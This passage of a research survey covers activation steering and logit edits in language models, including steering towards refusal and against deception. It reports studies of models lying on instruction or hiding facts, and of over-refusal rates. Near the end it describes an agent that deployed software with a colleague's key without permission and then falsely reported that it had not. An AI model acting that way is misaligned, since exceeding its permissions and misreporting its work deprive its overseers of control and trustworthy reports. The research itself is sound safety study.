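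In the middle layers, steering did more than a direct edit to the output scores. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared the steering vector with a vector of equal length built from the unembedding rows for the tools' names. Near the output, this name vector switched at least as many calls as steering, but in the middle layers of all three models they examined, steering switched more. They also removed the part of the steering vector parallel to the name vector and restored its original length. At the best middle layers, 92 to 100% of the switches remained, but at the last layer no more than 2 of the 210 pairs still switched.

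This shows that the middle-layer vectors did not directly boost a name's score, but not that they changed how the model understood the request, because later layers may convert a quite different direction into the same name. Gao and colleagues' gradients would be a stronger test because they include the effect of those layers.

Results for the tools whose names begin with "get" suggest that the middle-layer vectors carried limited information. Steering in earlier layers at the usual strength couldn't separate these tools either. At almost three times that strength, it succeeded in 24 of 36 trials in Gemma 3 4B, but in none in Qwen 3 4B and 2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

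The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for mathematics also worked differently at the last layer, where they mainly made "To" the first word of the answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector raised average accuracy on six tests from 14.3% to 29.4%. A vector at layer 14 of 28 reached 40.0%, and one at the first layer reached 35.1%. The unsteered model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token, so much of the last-layer gain may have come from making the model's choices less random.

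Depth alone doesn't explain these results. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, less than the last-layer vector, which Sinii and colleagues attribute to the normalising step at layer 25. Vectors at nearly every earlier layer still did better than the last-layer vector, which suggests that steering can improve a model's mathematics in other ways besides giving it a good opening word.

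Steering a model to backtrack is a clearer example of an edit that works through later layers. Reasoning models sometimes backtrack, stopping partway through a solution to try another approach, often starting with "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, steered one such model, an 8B Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, towards this behaviour. Vectors from around layer 10 of 32 worked best. When they multiplied the layer-10 vector from the original Llama model by the unembedding matrix, it did not raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did raise the scores of such words directly but caused less backtracking.

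Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait", which should have favoured vectors that raise those words' scores directly. They found that the layer-10 vectors increased backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the original Llama model. A simple boost to "wait" should have worked in both, so the effect must depend on what the later layers of the reasoning model had learned to do. However, they studied only one reasoning model.

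*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that vectors from the early layers of a Llama model were also similar to the embeddings of individual tokens, though those from a Qwen model were not. An early-layer vector that resembles a token embedding may act more like an extra word in the input than a change in reasoning.

### Output edits as a method of their own

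In the simplified transformer of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) before rescaling, where α is the steering strength and M is the token's logit gain per unit of strength. A researcher who edits logits chooses this exponent directly, whereas a steering vector changes logits across the whole vocabulary, including those of tokens the researcher did not intend to affect.

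Researchers were controlling text at the output before steering vectors became common, and *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) places its method in this line of work. PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) used gradients to push a model towards a topic or tone as it generated text. GeDi (Krause and colleagues, 2021) used a second language model to estimate how well each possible next token fitted the desired kind of text. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) used a classifier trained to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would meet a condition.

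DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, also dates from 2021. It uses one model trained on desirable text and another trained on undesirable text, and adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

z′ = z + a(z_good − z_bad)

Here a sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment depends on all the text so far, so it can raise a word's score in one sentence and lower it in another. An edit to the output scores can therefore respond to context, even though it doesn't change the main model's activations. This method requires running two more models for every token.

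An and colleagues avoid that cost by preparing a fixed table of token scores. To steer towards simple English, for example, they count how often each token appears in simple texts and in harder ones. They calculate

s = ln(odds in simple texts) − ln(odds in other texts)

and divide s by an estimate of its statistical error, √(1/m + 1/n), where m and n are the two counts. (They also add a small smoothing term to the counts.) If a word appears 200 times in the simple texts and 100 times in an equally large set of harder ones, s is about 0.69 and the final score is 5.7. If it appears only twice and once, s is the same but the score is 0.6, because so few examples could easily be a coincidence.

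At each step, the method takes the model's 100 most likely next tokens and finds the 50 with the highest scores in the table. It adds 1.5 to their logits, which multiplies their odds relative to the other tokens by about 4.5. Restricting the boost to likely tokens helps prevent nonsense.

An and colleagues used the method to rewrite news articles at three reading levels and requests at three levels of politeness. GPT-4o judged whether each text matched the intended level.

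| Task | Model | Prompt alone | Logit edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The prompts were a weak baseline because neither model had been trained to follow instructions. An and colleagues argue that changing internal activations risks harming fluency and reasoning, but they did not test activation steering, so their results can't show whether a logit edit causes less harm for the same amount of control.

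They did show that the table of scores matters. Accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7% to 9.5% when they used the table for advanced texts instead. Like steering vectors, output edits can also be too strong. For reading level in the larger model, accuracy rose from 64.7% with a boost of 1.0 to a peak at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

These scores measure style, not whether the text is true or keeps its original meaning. In one elementary-level sample, a free continuation, the model discusses the Amazon and then says there are more rainforests "in other parts of Africa". Three human judges recognised the intended reading level in 63 to 78% of cases, depending on the level, which was less often than GPT-4o did.

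A fixed table also can't account for how a word is used. An and colleagues built one to reduce toxic language, and the token most strongly associated with toxic text was "you". The top 50 also included "her", "women" and "black". An edit based on this table would therefore tend to steer a model away from addressing the reader or mentioning certain groups of people, whether or not the text was toxic.

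### When an output edit is enough

A logit edit is the right tool for blocking specific tokens. Setting a token's logit to minus infinity guarantees that the model will never output it, which no ordinary steering vector can do. This suits banned words and answers that must come from a fixed list. However, the guarantee covers only the token, so the model may still spell a banned word with other tokens or use a synonym.

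Choosing the language of an answer is a less clear case. Favouring German tokens may be enough to start a reply in German, and the model will then tend to continue in German. But languages share names, numbers and parts of words, so a fixed list of tokens will also favour some text in other languages. Continuing the boost throughout the reply could distort the German, just as too strong a boost spoiled the reading levels.

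An output edit can also correct a model that can tell the two kinds of case apart but generally prefers one answer. The edit works if a single constant improves results for both kinds of case on new questions. If it only replaces some mistakes with others, as the edits of Yuan and Vlachos did at full strength, the model needs a different fix.

Directly editing the output scores is a poor choice when the unwanted behaviour depends on the model's earlier computation. If a model's loan decisions depend on applicants' names, forcing the word "approve" doesn't remove that dependence, which may still affect the interest rate or the explanation. A late steering vector that acts like a logit edit has the same weakness. Yuan and Vlachos warn that an edit meant to suppress harmful answers could merely favour the tokens that begin a refusal. They did not test this, but it is plausible because refusals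 tend to open with a few stock phrases.

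## Studies of steering towards refusal of harmful requests

A developer who steers a model towards refusal wants it to turn down harmful requests, including disguised ones, and to keep answering harmless ones as well as before. The refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the steering has worked, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Most studies that compare layers measure little besides refusals, and most that measure how much steering worsens answers to harmless requests steer at only one set of layers.

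### Sweeps that count refusals

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, steered Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features. They compared pairs of prompts, one with the wanted attribute and one with its opposite, then strengthened the features active only in the first and set to zero those active only in the second. They tested this at each layer, and refusals of malicious instructions peaked when they steered at roughly layers 8 to 13 of 26, or 31 to 50% of the way through. Refusals peaked at about the same layers with difference-in-means steering.

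The researchers measured text quality only at layer 10. The Flesch–Kincaid score in the last column rises with longer words and sentences, and they take a higher score as a sign of richer text.

| Steering at layer 10 | Malicious requests refused | Grammar errors per 100 tokens | Flesch–Kincaid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 0.46 | 10.3 |
| Vector from one pair of prompts | 98.5% | 0.68 | 8.7 |
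| Difference in means | 99.0% | 1.05 | 9.9 |
| Sparse features | 100% | 0.64 | 11.2 |

The unsteered model already refused 188 of the 200 requests, so the comparison between methods depends on the other 12. The quality measures are also weak. In one example, the model steered with difference in means began writing the requested malicious script, then filled it with repeated apologies. A grammar checker would find few errors in that output. He and colleagues didn't test knowledge or reasoning, and without quality scores at other layers, their sweep can't show whether steering in the middle of the network also does the least damage.

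An older study, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), found a similar depth. It steered Llama 2 13B's representation of the user's character at every other layer from 5 to 39 of 40. Steering changed how often the model refused, with the largest effect at layer 13, a third of the way through. The paper suggests, but does not test, that this is because middle layers come after the model has processed the input and before it selects output words. *Steering by Influence* gives a similar explanation.

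The clearest layer sweep of steering towards refusal is in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), which studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The model often answered harmful requests in Indian languages, although its activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests in those languages too. Kompella and Mahajan took the difference in mean activations between harmful requests and matched harmless ones, and added it at every step while the model wrote. They then counted the refusals among the harmful requests that the model had answered without steering.

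| Layer | Depth | Now refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 87% |
| 8 | 42% | 93% |
| 10 | 53% | 80% |
| 12 | 63% | 47% |
| 14 | 74% | 29% |

The coefficient was the same at every layer. At layer 10, the push was about 27% of the residual stream's length. It was probably a smaller share at later layers, which could explain some of the decline. Small differences between layers may also be noise, because the same edit at layer 10 made the model refuse 65% of harmful requests in the main test, rather than 80%. In that test, the model refused only 4% of harmless requests. Kompella and Mahajan don't report the refusal rate on harmless requests for layers 5 and 8, where the push was probably stronger relative to the stream.

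Kompella and Mahajan found that repeating the edit at every step mattered. When they added the vector at layer 10 in a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers and was gone by the output. They conclude that the refusal builds up over many tokens. This may be true only of models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

In these sweeps, the best layer for refusal differs from model to model. The sweeps count refusals in free text, which matters because Raj's steering towards refusal raised multiple-choice scores without producing more free-text refusals.

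### Why very early layers do worse

The first few layers of a model do not yet represent whether a request is harmful. The word "kill" appears both in a question about ending a computer process and in one about poisoning a neighbour, and only later layers combine it with enough of the sentence to distinguish the two. A steering vector computed from the early layers is therefore likely to reflect vocabulary and topic much more than harm.

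*Selective Steering* projected Qwen2.5-7B's average activations for harmful and harmless requests onto a single refusal-related direction. The two projections overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers and moved somewhat closer together near the output. Consistent with this, research on removing refusals found that editing a fixed early or late half of the network worked far less well than editing layers chosen because the two kinds of request separate there.

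*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found the same delay in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. The direction for refusing dangerous content had almost no effect on the model's behaviour at layer 9 and its largest effect at layer 20. A second direction, for declining questions about the model itself, had a moderate effect at layer 9. The earliest useful layer can therefore depend on the kind of refusal, even within one model.

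Steering can push any request towards refusal, but the model must recognise which requests are harmful if it is to refuse only those. Suppose a model refuses once an internal harm score passes 6. If disguised harmful requests score 4 and harmless ones score 0, adding 3 to every score makes the model refuse only the harmful requests, while adding 7 makes it refuse everything. If both kinds still score about 1 at the steered layer, adding the same amount to both cannot separate them, and the result depends on what later layers add. Later layers can still add a lot, which is probably why steering at layer 5 worked in Sarvam-30B.

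The other explanation for failures in early layers is that strong steering damages the text. *CLaS-Bench* reports such damage from steering early layers of Llama 3.1 8B to change the language of its answers. For refusal, this explanation is still an assumption, because neither He and colleagues nor Kompella and Mahajan report text quality layer by layer.

### When late edits help

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, report a case where late layers worked better. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards a compliant persona, which suppressed refusals, and then tried to restore them. Under this persona, Llama refused 2% of 313 harmful requests. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 of 32 raised the rate only to 3%, compared with 43% at layer 22 and 66% at layers 22 and 24 together. In Qwen, the late edits restored the normal refusal rate of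 about 70%, while the edit at layer 14 lowered the rate further.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal in late layers, after the model has computed it. The order of the edits could explain this more simply. They added the persona vector after layer 14 and before layer 22, so it came after the early refusal edit and before the late one. Their strongest result, that removing the persona direction restored refusals to 97% in Llama, has a similar problem because they removed the direction at the layer where they had added it. A better test would set the persona with a prompt, so that it affected the whole network, and then compare refusal edits at each depth.

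Kompella and Mahajan found another late edit that worked, although it doesn't use a steering vector. In the last layer of Sarvam-30B, the attention block pushed against refusal while the feed-forward block pushed towards it. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Perplexity rose by only 9%, and the model refused just 1 of 35 harmless requests. Doubling the feed-forward block's output, by contrast, damaged the text and more than doubled perplexity.

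The late edit therefore had small side effects when it weakened something that opposed refusal, and large ones when it forced the refusal itself. Kompella and Mahajan did not measure perplexity for steering at layer 10, so their results don't show which depth has smaller side effects for the same number of refusals.

Late edits can also be less specific. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, steering at layer 31 of 42 with the direction for refusing dangerous content also affected refusals of questions about the model itself. It influenced how the model worded a refusal as well as whether it refused. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that late edits followed an answer's letter more than its meaning.

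### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the most direct side effect of steering towards refusal. He and colleagues didn't test for it with their safety vector, but they did with a vector that combined safety, fairness and truthfulness. The combined vector raised refusals of malicious requests from 94% to 98% and refusals of ordinary prompts about groups of people from 2% to 6%. Both rates rose by four percentage points, but harmless prompts are far more common in normal use.

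*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) searched across layers and steering strengths for a setting that restores refusal of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B under an attack that had stopped the model from refusing. The best settings restored refusal for 71 to 83% of harmful requests, but the model then also refused 40 to 50% of harmless ones. Higher strengths made the output incoherent. The search found no layer that avoided the problem, though it covered only this small model and this attack.

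A monitor that read the same internal representation without changing it flagged every harmful request in the test and no harmless ones. The model's activations therefore contained enough information to tell the two kinds of request apart, but adding the harm direction to the activations on every request made the model refuse both kinds.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that, at layer 12 of the model it studied, the harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay among the ones it answered, not near the harmful ones. A detector reading that layer might not mistake them for harmful ones. However, the evidence is a plot of the two main axes of variation, and the groups could still differ along others. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) treats wrongful refusal as a separate target, with its own vector built from harmless requests that sound dangerous.

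### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Conditional steering adds a detector, or gate, that determines whether to steer. The gate can read activations at one layer while steering changes them at another, so the two layers can be chosen separately.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tested a gate on 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as running a fundraising campaign. Their edit turns off sparse autoencoder features that support the harmful answer and, for the first part of the reply, strengthens features associated with refusing. It can draw on every layer, with a weighting by depth that favours layers near the point where the model commits to a type of response. The gate averages the features over the prompt and compares the result with a pattern learned from known harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base:

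| | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Broken text | MMLU-Pro | Harmless outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Steering every prompt | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Steering with the gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

The gate prevented almost all the loss of ability, measured by a harder version of MMLU, and kept almost all of the benefit. It also kept refusals of matched harmless requests close to the normal rate. The column for broken text matters because another method in the comparison cut harmful answers to 43.7% partly by turning a fifth of its replies into broken text.

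The starting point of 90.3% exaggerates how unsafe a typical chatbot is. Qwen3.5-4B-Base has not had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the researchers revised the requests until this model answered most of them. They also didn't compare steering at different depths, so the results show the value of choosing when to steer but provide little evidence about which layers to steer.

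With a gate that works this well, the system could return a standard refusal instead of steering the model. Steering has an advantage when the gate is uncertain, because mild steering still lets the model answer a harmless request. The developer can also steer at individual tokens after the answer has begun, which is impossible if the system decides from the prompt alone.

### Shifts in other safety behaviours

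A gate also limits side effects on behaviours other than refusal, though not completely. Siu and colleagues steered three models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured how much other behaviours changed. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep talking, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

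The direction of these shifts was hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. In the harmfulness tests, models were steered towards answering, so the results can't show which behaviours would shift under steering towards refusal.

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, steering had a stronger effect on harmfulness, but side effects often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with a gate kept the stronger effect and reduced side effects to nearly the level seen with the filter. The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, even gated steering against hallucination made the model more biased and less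 likely to refuse harmful requests. Siu and colleagues don't report side effects by depth, so these shifts could be larger or smaller at other layers.

### Steering throughout a conversation

A refusal has to hold for a whole conversation, and damage from steering at every token can accumulate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this over conversations of five to ten turns. They steered towards honesty and compassion in models instructed to be deceptive or dismissive, and left refusal to future work.

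In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, the best layers for steering were 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion, about a third of the way through. At high strengths, steering towards compassion with a fixed vector sharply reduced coherence when applied beyond layer 30, contrary to the intuition that later edits are gentler. However, the researchers measured strength in natural contrasts, so the later interventions may have been larger relative to the residual stream.

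They compared the fixed vector with two methods that, like Cheng and Amo Alonso's, edit only what falls on the wrong side of a boundary. One moves such tokens to a set target, and the other reflects them across the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the unwanted and wanted behaviours average −4 and 4. At standard strength, three tokens would then move as follows:

| Starting position | Fixed vector | Set target | Reflection |
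|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

All three methods treat the worst token the same way, but the fixed vector also pushes the good token far beyond the normal range. Every method maintained the desired behaviour throughout the conversations. The fixed vector caused the most repetition, and the coherence of its output also declined in the ten-turn conversations about compassion. It lowered scores on all three ability tests, even at its best setting.

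Reflection preserved ability best. The set target did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, tokens from ordinary prompts fell near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method edited text that needed no correction, as a badly calibrated gate would.

### Training the model's internal representations

Developers can also build the defence into the weights. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as separate directions. It reports that disguised requests succeed by suppressing one or both directions while the model reads the prompt. The harm signal often returns once the model starts writing the harmful answer, but too late to trigger a refusal. The training method rewards the model for activating both directions together on harmful requests, in the prompt and in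 the answer, and neither on harmless ones.

The researchers applied this method at late layers, 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and most distinct in the late layers, so the researchers could train each one separately only in those late layers. They compared their method with circuit breakers and RepBend, which also train internal representations, and with CAST, a conditional steering method.

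| Model | Defence | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
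| Qwen2.5 7B | Circuit breakers | 50.9% | 5.7% | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RepBend | 1.9% | 100% | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAST | 58.9% | 12.6% | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

RepBend is another example of why attack success is a poor measure by itself, since in Qwen it stopped nearly every attack by refusing everything. HARC did well on all three measures, although a second test of harmless requests showed a slight rise in refusals in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%. Requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded about 30% of the time. The model barely represented them as harmful at any point, so the training had little signal to strengthen. CAST's weak results show that a gate depends on the accuracy of its detector, though Chua and colleagues ran it as a baseline and its developers might have tuned it better.

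HARC's success in late layers doesn't contradict the steering studies that favour earlier ones. Its training objective uses activations at layers 25 to 28, but training can meet that objective by changing weights in earlier layers. Another part of the objective directly trains the model on the wording of refusals. Chua and colleagues don't report applying the same objective at other depths. Training at layer 12, where the two directions nearly coincide, would show whether the late position matters or linking harm to refusal is enough.

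## Studies of steering against deception

Deception is harder to measure than refusal, because a lie can read exactly like the truth, while a refusal usually shows in the first few words of an answer. Researchers need to know both the true answer and that the model had it, so many put the truth in the prompt, along with an instruction or an incentive to hide it. The studies also differ in how much they can show about the effect of depth. Herbster and colleagues compared layers before choosing one a third of the way through an 80-layer model, and one study below repeats its intervention at every layer. The others fix a group of layers in advance or steer all of them.

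### A layer sweep for honesty

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, steered Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, away from manipulating its users. For each question they wrote a plain prompt and a provoking one that told the model, for example, to imply expertise it lacked or invent urgency. They collected an answer to each prompt, one mostly honest and one manipulative.

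They didn't use difference in means. Instead they trained a vector at each layer on a single example, adjusting it until the model was likely to write the honest answer even after the provoking prompt. They then measured how surprising the steered model found each answer:

surprisal = −(1/T) × sum of ln p over the answer's T tokens

Here p is the probability the model gives each token. A surprisal of 1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of e⁻¹, about 37%.

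Steering worked best at layers 8 to 13, or 31 to 50% of the way through the model, where honest answers had a surprisal below 1.0 and manipulative ones were much less likely. After layer 17, the manipulative answers were again more likely than the honest ones. The late vectors probably failed to override the prompt rather than making the model dishonest, since the model had written the manipulative answers in response to the provoking prompts and they were therefore likely even without steering.

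Steering in the earliest layers made both answers improbable, which Eshuijs and colleagues see as a possible sign of damaged text. However, surprisal only scores two fixed texts, so an honest answer in different words would look as bad as nonsense. They checked the quality of freely written answers with steering at layer 10 rather than in the earliest layers.

Steering at late layers may have failed partly because the vectors were too weak. The trained vectors grew much longer after layer 13, which Eshuijs and colleagues interpret as steering becoming harder. But a late vector has to be longer to give the same relative dose. Training lasted at most 30 steps with the same learning rate at every layer, so it may have ended before the late vectors were long enough. Rescaling all the vectors to the same relative dose would help show whether weak vectors contributed to the failure.

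### Whether the timing explanation holds

Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that honesty steering works best after the model has processed the context but before its deceptive intentions have fully formed. As evidence, they compare the activations at the last token of plain and provoking prompts. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 up to layer 7, then fell to about 0.75 by layer 15. The steepest fall overlaps with the best layers for steering.

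That overlap is weak support for the explanation, because any two prompts with different instructions should diverge once attention has carried the instructions to the last token. Asking for French instead of English might produce a similar curve. The curve also doesn't show when the deceptive answer forms, which is the other part of the explanation.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, provide better evidence because they intervened in the model's processing. They told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and blocked attention between chosen tokens at successive layers. A chat prompt ends with a few fixed formatting tokens. At these tokens, the model took in information from the subject of the question around layer 10 and from the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. It gathered the result at the final token around layer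 13. Blocking any of these steps made the model worse at lying. This model therefore forms much of the lie 31 to 41% of the way through its layers, close to the best steering depths in Gemma.

Huan and colleagues also found that switching off feed-forward blocks at the formatting tokens reduced lying most around layer 2, so some of the computation needed for lying happens much earlier. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the critical layers came later. They put them at 13 to 23 in one place and 10 to 20 in another. Raj also found that this model responded best to steering at a later depth than the Llama models did.

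If the explanation is right, the best steering layer is tied to a stage of the computation rather than a fixed depth, and it should come later in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Huan and colleagues located this stage in both models, but they steered only a fixed group of layers, so they didn't test this prediction.

### Groups of layers chosen in advance

Huan and colleagues steered six neighbouring layers at once. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) steered 17 layers of QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered 14 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. None of the three studies repeated the experiment with a different group of layers.

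| Study | Layers | Depth | Effect | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | 10–15 of 32 | 31–47% | Honest answers when told to lie rose from 20% to 60% | MMLU fell from 61.3% to 59.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 39–55 of 64 | 61–86% | Steering towards lying raised lies from 0% to 40% | 8% of answers broke the required format |
| Luikham | 19–32 of 80 | 24–40% | Omission score fell from 49.7 to 14.2 | Coherence fell from 100 to 97 |

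The table can't show which depth is best, because the models, prompts, measures and doses all differ. Pushes at several layers also accumulate. Luikham's vectors had length 1 before scaling, so 14 pushes at a coefficient of 1.5 could add up to a length of 21 if they all pointed the same way. Wang and colleagues made 17 pushes of length 15, which could add up to 255 under the same condition. Converting these totals into relative doses would require knowing the length of the stream in each model.

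Huan and colleagues chose their layers partly from the attention experiments and partly because the lying direction separated all 200 of their training pairs in those layers. The loss on MMLU was small but didn't grow steadily with steering strength. Accuracy was slightly lower at half strength (59.4%) than at full strength, and steering towards lying at half strength lowered it to 57.1%. MMLU may understate the damage to longer answers, as it did in Raj's study.

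When Huan and colleagues had the model act as a salesperson, steering it towards honesty generally reduced sales. But at a given level of honesty, the model sold more with steering than when they varied only the personality described in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues chose their layers because classifiers detected deception reliably from about layer 39 onwards, and they stopped before layer 56 to avoid the layers that prepare the output. Their main experiment made the model lie. In another, the model played characters with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and a second model scored its answers for deception from 0 to 1. Steering towards honesty lowered the average score from 0.70 to 0.59. Prompting the model to be honest worked better, lowering it to 0.53.

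In the lying experiment, the model sometimes reached an honest conclusion in its reasoning and then gave the false answer. This would fit a late edit that overrides the answer's label, although the steering was also active while the model reasoned. Someone who read only the reasoning would have expected an honest answer.

### How dose and direction affect omission

Luikham's prompts gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it. In one prompt, an assistant compiles a factory's safety log and knows that a failed guard on a press injured a worker. Reporting this would bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether the guard caused an injury. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for omission, fabrication and coherence.

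Luikham built directions from lies the model told on instruction and lies it told spontaneously, recording the activations either at the last token of the prompt or during the answer. The table shows the omission score for each direction, with coherence in brackets. Without steering, the omission score was 49.7 and coherence was 100.

| Direction | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
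| Instructed, end of prompt | 25.6 (99) | 17.4 (99) | 14.2 (97) |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | 25.8 (100) | 14.0 (100) | 23.3 (99) |
| Instructed, answer | 31.8 (100) | 26.3 (99) | 61.1 (92) |
| Spontaneous, answer | 37.4 (99) | 55.2 (82) | 75.4 (56) |
| Six random directions | 47.4–55.1 | 44.7–59.9 | 40.2–63.8 |

The drop to 14.2 is far outside the range for random directions, so the direction matters. But the spontaneous direction from the end of the prompt did just as well at a strength of 1.0, with no loss of coherence. The directions taken from the answers reduced omission at low strength but raised it above its starting level at high strength. Incoherent text also leaves out facts, so part of that rise may come from damage to the text rather than deception. The coherence scores are probably too high. In a check of 120 answers, those the model judge scored below 90 for coherence averaged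 50 from the judge and 24 from a human.

The model seldom fabricated facts without being told to, so Luikham looked separately at the few answers in which it did. At a strength of 1.0, the instructed direction made 97% of these answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. A study without a random control could therefore mistake the effect of any push of that size for the effect of its honesty vector.

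### What counts as an honest answer

An edit that stops a model from making false statements may leave it evasive, silent or incoherent. Whether this counts as success depends on the measure.

Huan and colleagues treated lies of omission and lies of commission, which state something false, as opposite ends of one direction. They had the model play a malicious liar and comment on a burnt cake. When steered towards commission, it claimed that every country on earth had banned the cake, and when steered towards omission, it said only, "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?" Steering the model away from false statements with a vector built this way also steers it towards leaving out the truth.

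In their attention experiments, Huan and colleagues gave 9 points to a convincing lie, 6 to a weaker one, 3 to gibberish and 0 to the truth, so an edit that only broke the text would have cut a convincing lie's score by two thirds. They report, however, that most answers at the extremes they highlight were clear lies or clear truths.

Luikham's judge erred in the opposite direction, sometimes marking an answer as an omission because it left out a background detail, even though it gave the user everything they needed. The judge also tended to treat omission and fabrication as mutually exclusive, so a model that replaced a missing fact with a false one could appear to omit less.

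The most detailed scheme comes from Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*. In their game, four AI agents choose between four rooms, three with food and one that is deadly. One agent knows which room is deadly, and food is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. The informed agent counts as honest if it names the deadly room, hints that the room is risky, or steers the others away without giving a reason. It counts as deceptive if it

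- proposes the deadly room to another agent,
- makes a false statement about a room's safety or about what it knows,
- offers to take the deadly room and then goes elsewhere, or
- stays silent or endorses a plan that sends another agent there.

A mixture of honest and deceptive behaviour counts as neither. These rules treat silence as deception, but not a hedged warning. That suits the game, where silence can lead to another agent's death, but it greatly affects the results. Grok 4.6 was deceptive in every game by this standard, and 69% of its games fell into the category for silence or endorsing a dangerous plan. A definition limited to false statements would exclude most of those games.

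### Agents that misreport their work

An agent that reports on its own actions can do as much harm by saying nothing as by lying. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studies agents that act without permission and then write a report. In one case, the 30-billion-parameter model Muse-Glimmer deployed software with a colleague's personal key, asked for permission afterwards and was refused. It then reported that the deployment could not proceed, although it had already deployed the software.

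Fayyazi and colleagues built an honesty direction by sampling many reports from the same point in an episode. They averaged the activations separately for honest and lying reports, then took the difference between the two averages. Both groups continue from the same text, so the task and context cancel out. They read activations at five layers between 50 and 90% of the way through the model. They then steered at five layers, probably the same ones, while the model reasoned and wrote.

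On 110 new episodes, 67% of reports were false when the model was steered along a random direction and 45% when steered along the honesty direction. The share of episodes with a usable report also fell, from 96% with the random direction to 80% with the honesty direction. If missing reports counted as failures, the failure rates would be about 68% and about 56%, and the benefit would shrink from 22 points to about 12.

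The useful range of strengths was also narrow. These are the results on the episodes used for development:

| Strength | False reports without steering | False reports with steering | Usable reports with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 73% | 65% | 87% |
| 6 | 72% | 67% | 90% |
| 8 | 73% | 43% | 77% |

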